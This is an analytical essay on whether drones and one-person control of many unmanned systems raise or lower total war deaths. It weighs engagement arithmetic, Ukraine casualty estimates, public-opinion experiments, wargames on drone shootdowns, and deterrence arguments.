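Strict control can reduce the deaths in each attack, but a war's death toll also depends on the number of attacks. A side whose soldiers are safer may attack more often or fight longer. The evidence on this mostly compares unmanned systems with crewed aircraft or ground troops, so it applies only indirectly to one person commanding many systems.

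### Frequency times severity

If an engagement is any clash or strike in which people could die, then:

total deaths = number of engagements × average deaths per engagement

In a hypothetical war, two armies fight 100 engagements that kill an average of 10 people each, so 1,000 people die. In the same war with unmanned systems on one side, average deaths per engagement fall by 30%, to 7, but the number of engagements rises to 150. The war then kills 1,050 people, 5% more than without the unmanned systems.

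| Who dies | Before, per engagement | Before, in 100 engagements | After, per engagement | After, in 150 engagements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers on the side with unmanned systems | 4 | 400 | 1 | 150 |
| Enemy soldiers | 5 | 500 | 5 | 750 |
| Civilians | 1 | 100 | 1 | 150 |
| Everyone | 10 | 1,000 | 7 | 1,050 |

The side with the unmanned systems could truthfully say it had cut its own deaths from 400 to 150. Total deaths would have stayed below 1,000 if engagements had risen by less than 43%, because 10/7 is about 1.43.

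The extra 50 engagements could come from more frequent fighting or a longer war. At 10 engagements a month, the original 100 take 10 months. The armies could reach 150 by fighting 15 a month for the same 10 months, or 10 a month for 15 months. The war might last longer because a government that loses fewer soldiers is under less pressure to settle.

Even without any extra engagements, three more enemy deaths in each one would cancel out the three lives saved on the other side.

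The danger may also move to people far from the fighting. Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, quote the philosopher Grégoire Chamayou's warning that an enemy who can't reach soldiers will turn to civilians, who are easier targets. A count of battlefield deaths would not include people killed by a bomb in a distant city, so those deaths have to be added to the total.

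One-to-many command probably affects the number of engagements more than the political risk of each one, since the drones have no crew whether an operator directs one or several. Where operators are scarce, letting one person direct five drones makes more attacks possible. If that doubled the 150 engagements to 300, deaths per engagement would have to fall from 7 to 3.5 to keep total deaths the same.

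### Drones' share of casualties in Ukraine

*Drone Swarms Go to War*, an article about Ukraine's swarm software, calls drones the leading cause of death for soldiers on both sides of the war. It cites a New York Times estimate that they account for 70% to 80% of battlefield casualties, but doesn't explain how the estimate was made or which months it covers.

The counting method could greatly change the estimate of the drones' share. Hospital records leave out soldiers who died on the battlefield. A tally based on video would probably overstate the drones' share, because drone units film many of their strikes, while an artillery crew often can't see whom it has hit.

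Even an exact figure for drones' share of casualties would not show whether drones had increased the total. Suppose a stretch of front has 1,000 casualties a month, 100 of them from drones and 900 from other weapons. If drones later cause 75% of the casualties, the monthly total could have fallen to 600 (450 from drones and 150 from other weapons), with drones mostly replacing deadlier artillery fire. It could equally have risen by 60%, to 1,600 (1,200 from drones and 400 from other weapons).

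Comparing total deaths would help, but it would not settle the question. Hancock reported an accelerating death rate among Russian soldiers, but larger armies, more assaults or a better supply of shells could also have contributed.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a Hoover Institution fellow who has studied unmanned weapons for years, thinks drones have made war "bloodier and more lethal", despite hopes that machines would take the risks instead of people. Her experience gives her opinion some weight, but she cites no casualty figures to support it.

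### Does safety make people readier to fight?

Theories of why states fight give some reason to expect more wars when one side's losses fall. Two governments in a dispute can often find a settlement that both prefer to war, because war would harm both. Walsh and Schulzke describe this as a "bargaining range", which can be expressed in numbers.

Say that a disputed territory is worth 100 to each government, each has an even chance of winning it, and each would suffer losses equivalent to 10 in a war. Each can expect 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting, so both would prefer any settlement that gives the first government between 40 and 60. If drones reduce the first government's losses to 2, it can expect 48 from fighting and will reject anything less. The governments can still settle, but the range shrinks to between 48 and 60.

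UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force by making it seem less risky to a government. American drone strikes rose from around 50 under President George W. Bush to more than 500, according to Political Violence at a Glance's *How Will Trump Wage War?* (2017).

But some of those strikes may have replaced attacks by crewed aircraft. *Presidential Risk Orientation and Force Employment Decisions* (Macdonald and Schneider, 2017) argues that President Obama relied on drones because he was averse to risk, while President Bush was readier to use crewed aircraft. Macdonald and Schneider measured their attitudes to risk by analysing the verbs they used. Those attitudes may help explain each president's choice of weapon, but they can't show how many strikes either would have ordered without drones.

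Experiments can separate the weapon's effect on public support from the president's. Walsh and Schulzke gave a nationally representative sample of 1,000 American adults a mock news story about al-Qaeda camps in Yemen. Each person read a randomly assigned version in which the United States attacked with drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers, then rated their support from 1 to 7.

Readers had 28% lower odds of fully supporting the attack when it used paratroopers instead of drones, after adjustment for party, age and other characteristics. For example, if 40% fully supported the drone strike, about 32% would fully support sending paratroopers. In a second sample of 1,202 people, recruited through an online job site, the odds were 35% to 37% lower. Neither group clearly preferred drones to crewed aircraft, probably because Americans think their pilots are already fairly safe. The story reinforced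 that view by saying the militants were believed to have no weapons that could hit the planes.

Another of their experiments tested whether drones make people careless about the alternatives to force. Its 1,147 participants read about a plan to help Iraqi troops defend a bridge. Half were told that other options, such as sending the Iraqis weapons, would probably work, and half that they probably wouldn't. Those told that the alternatives would probably work were 10% to 20% less likely to support the attack, whether it involved drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops. So readers of the drone version did consider the alternatives, which we wouldn't expect if drones made force seem to have no drawbacks.

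This is evidence against the fear that drones make the public indifferent to peaceful options. But a government that wants to attack seldom tells its citizens that an alternative would probably work, and many strikes never come up for public debate.

The preference for drones over ground troops may come from what readers assume about the mission rather than from the drones themselves. Readers told that a government has chosen drones may guess that the mission is too dangerous for soldiers, and so picture a different conflict from readers told that it has chosen ground troops. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, therefore ran three new experiments in which the weather determined the choice of weapon. Support for drones and ground troops no longer differed.

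*Prone to Drone* reports the opposite. People in its experiments saw drones as less risky than ground forces, and this increased their support for military action. The weather experiments better isolate the weapon's effect, because weather reveals nothing about how dangerous the enemy is. Walsh was also revising his own earlier result, which counts in their favour.

Julia Macdonald and Schneider instead asked which aircraft people would choose, in a November 2015 survey of 2,148 American adults published in CNAS's *U.S. Public Support for Drone Strikes* (2016). When the enemy had strong air defences, 58% chose unmanned aircraft, compared with 23% when it had none. The share who wanted no strike hardly changed between the two cases. People also tended to reject strikes on unimportant targets, whichever aircraft carried them out. When civilians were at high risk, more people chose crewed aircraft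 (25%) than unmanned ones (16%).

Danger to pilots may affect support for a strike as well as the choice of aircraft. The survey can't rule this out, because every respondent could choose a drone. If crewed aircraft had been the only option, more people might have rejected the dangerous mission. In that case, the drone option kept them in favour of a strike they would otherwise have opposed.

The overall effect on opinion still seems small. The survey report estimates that a preference for unmanned aircraft may increase approval of air strikes by only 10 to 15 percent, and Macdonald and Schneider write elsewhere that leaders would win "only slightly more support" with an unmanned campaign. If attacks rose in proportion to approval, the invented war would have 15 percent more engagements at 7 deaths each, killing 805 people instead of the original 1,000. But leaders can order strikes without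 asking the public, so attacks could rise by much more than approval does, or not at all.

The newest large survey covers military AI more broadly. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 each from the United States, China, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. They rated six uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

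People in every country rated the system that kills without human intervention lowest, but its average was below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. Support for military AI rose by 0.45 points for each extra point on a scale of AI's perceived benefits to society, and by 0.17 for each extra point on a hawkishness scale.

The survey had no question about whether people would be more willing to start a war if their country had such systems. Hawks were more supportive, but they may support any weapon that makes their country stronger. The sample also leaves out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, whose citizens have much more experience of these weapons.

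### When someone shoots down a drone

Unmanned systems may make a crisis more likely to begin but less likely to grow. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested how American planners respond to losing a drone. Seven teams, totaling 28 people with military experience, each had 30 minutes to plan a response after Katunia, a fictional country, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams were told the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three were told it was a crewed plane and that the four people aboard had died.

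All three teams that lost a crew proposed military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft made no difference, the chance that the three teams proposing strikes would be exactly the three that lost a crew is 1 in 35 (about 3%). The teams' discussions also suggest that the type of aircraft mattered. One group agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator," while an officer whose team had lost a crew said that "the gloves are off".

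Lin-Greenberg then gave a similar scenario to 158 American officers, who chose among five responses, from no action to a limited air strike on the missile site. On average they chose milder responses when the aircraft was a drone than when it was crewed, even if the pilot survived.

Some real incidents fit the pattern. Russia publicly ignored Turkey's downing of a Russian drone in October 2015, but when Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet the next month, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In 2019, Iran destroyed an American drone worth $130 million, and the United States responded with a cyberattack. President Trump said a person aboard "would have made a big, big difference".

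This result calls for caution, partly because the teams represented military planners in one country, while elected leaders usually decide on retaliation. Not every team that lost a drone responded mildly. One wanted fighter jets to escort later drone flights, which would have put pilots in the disputed airspace, and threatened to use force if there was another attack. Lin-Greenberg also accepts that repeated losses could provoke a stronger response. In another wargame, he found that rivals may be more willing to shoot at drones.

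The drone lost in the game was also unarmed. If an armed drone kills ten soldiers before it crashes, the other side has ten deaths to avenge, and the lack of a pilot on board does not make that side less likely to retaliate. The experiment therefore supports the claim that countries show restraint after losing a drone, but not that they do so after a drone attacks them.

In an earlier abstract, Lin-Greenberg argues that drones lead states to use force more often but help limit escalation. Whether fewer people die depends on the size of each effect, and nobody has measured how often incidents occur or escalate with each type of aircraft. For example, if crewed aircraft are involved in 10 incidents, each with a 10% chance of starting a war that kills 1,000 people, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths. If drones are involved in 30 incidents, each with a 2% chance of starting such a war, the expected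 toll is 600. With more than 50 drone incidents, it would exceed 1,000.

Space Daily quotes his later book as saying that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder". Governments can use the less severe steps only if people have time to choose them, and systems that return fire automatically could take that time away.

### Can safer force prevent or shorten wars?

Supporters of unmanned systems can reply that the number of engagements may fall. Lin-Greenberg attributes one argument for this, "deterrence by detection", to Mahnken, Sharp and Kim. Drones watching a border can spot an army as it gathers, which gives the defender time to move its forces. An attacker who can't achieve surprise may decide not to attack.

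The mechanism is plausible and would require only an unarmed drone. But Lin-Greenberg describes the research on drones and escalation as largely conceptual, and he cites Lyall's contrary view that cheap drones can help a state restart a frozen conflict. Both views could be right in different places, since drones can help a defender decide where to put its troops and help an attacker find where those troops are missing. Armed drones could also either discourage or encourage an attack, because they increase the losses an attacker should expect but let it send fewer people.

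The best evidence that drone strikes can reduce violence comes from Pakistan, where *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence* linked the American programme to 51 to 86 fewer casualties a month. The strikes killed an average of 13 to 21 people a month over 16 years, according to totals from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, so the programme may have prevented more harm than it caused. However, that average understates monthly deaths at the campaign's height, when strikes were far more frequent, and the casualties prevented may include minor injuries. The insurgents also had no comparable drones to strike back with.

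Public expectations might also restrain governments. In another of Walsh and Schulzke's experiments, people read about attacks with the same number of civilian casualties. Those who had been led to expect fewer casualties felt more regret and more sympathy for the victims' families. So a government that praises its drones for their precision may face more criticism when they kill civilians. That could make it more careful or less willing to admit what happened.

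Ending the war earlier would reduce total deaths. In the invented war, 15 engagements a month with 7 deaths each kill 105 people a month, up from 100 before. Ending the war about two weeks early would bring the total back down from 1,050 to 1,000.

In combat models, total deaths can fall when only one side has an advantage and the loser withdraws early, but the gain disappears once both sides have the same equipment. Ukraine and Russia both have huge numbers of drones. Schneider writes that drones have slowed the war there and have "not brought either side to surrender or victory". Civilian casualties from short-range drones have risen sharply as the war has gone on.

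Drones may have prolonged the war in Ukraine by helping the country keep defending itself despite having too few infantry. Without them, Ukraine might already have lost, and fewer soldiers might have died in battle. But other people could then have died under occupation, and Ukrainians would have lost what they were fighting for.
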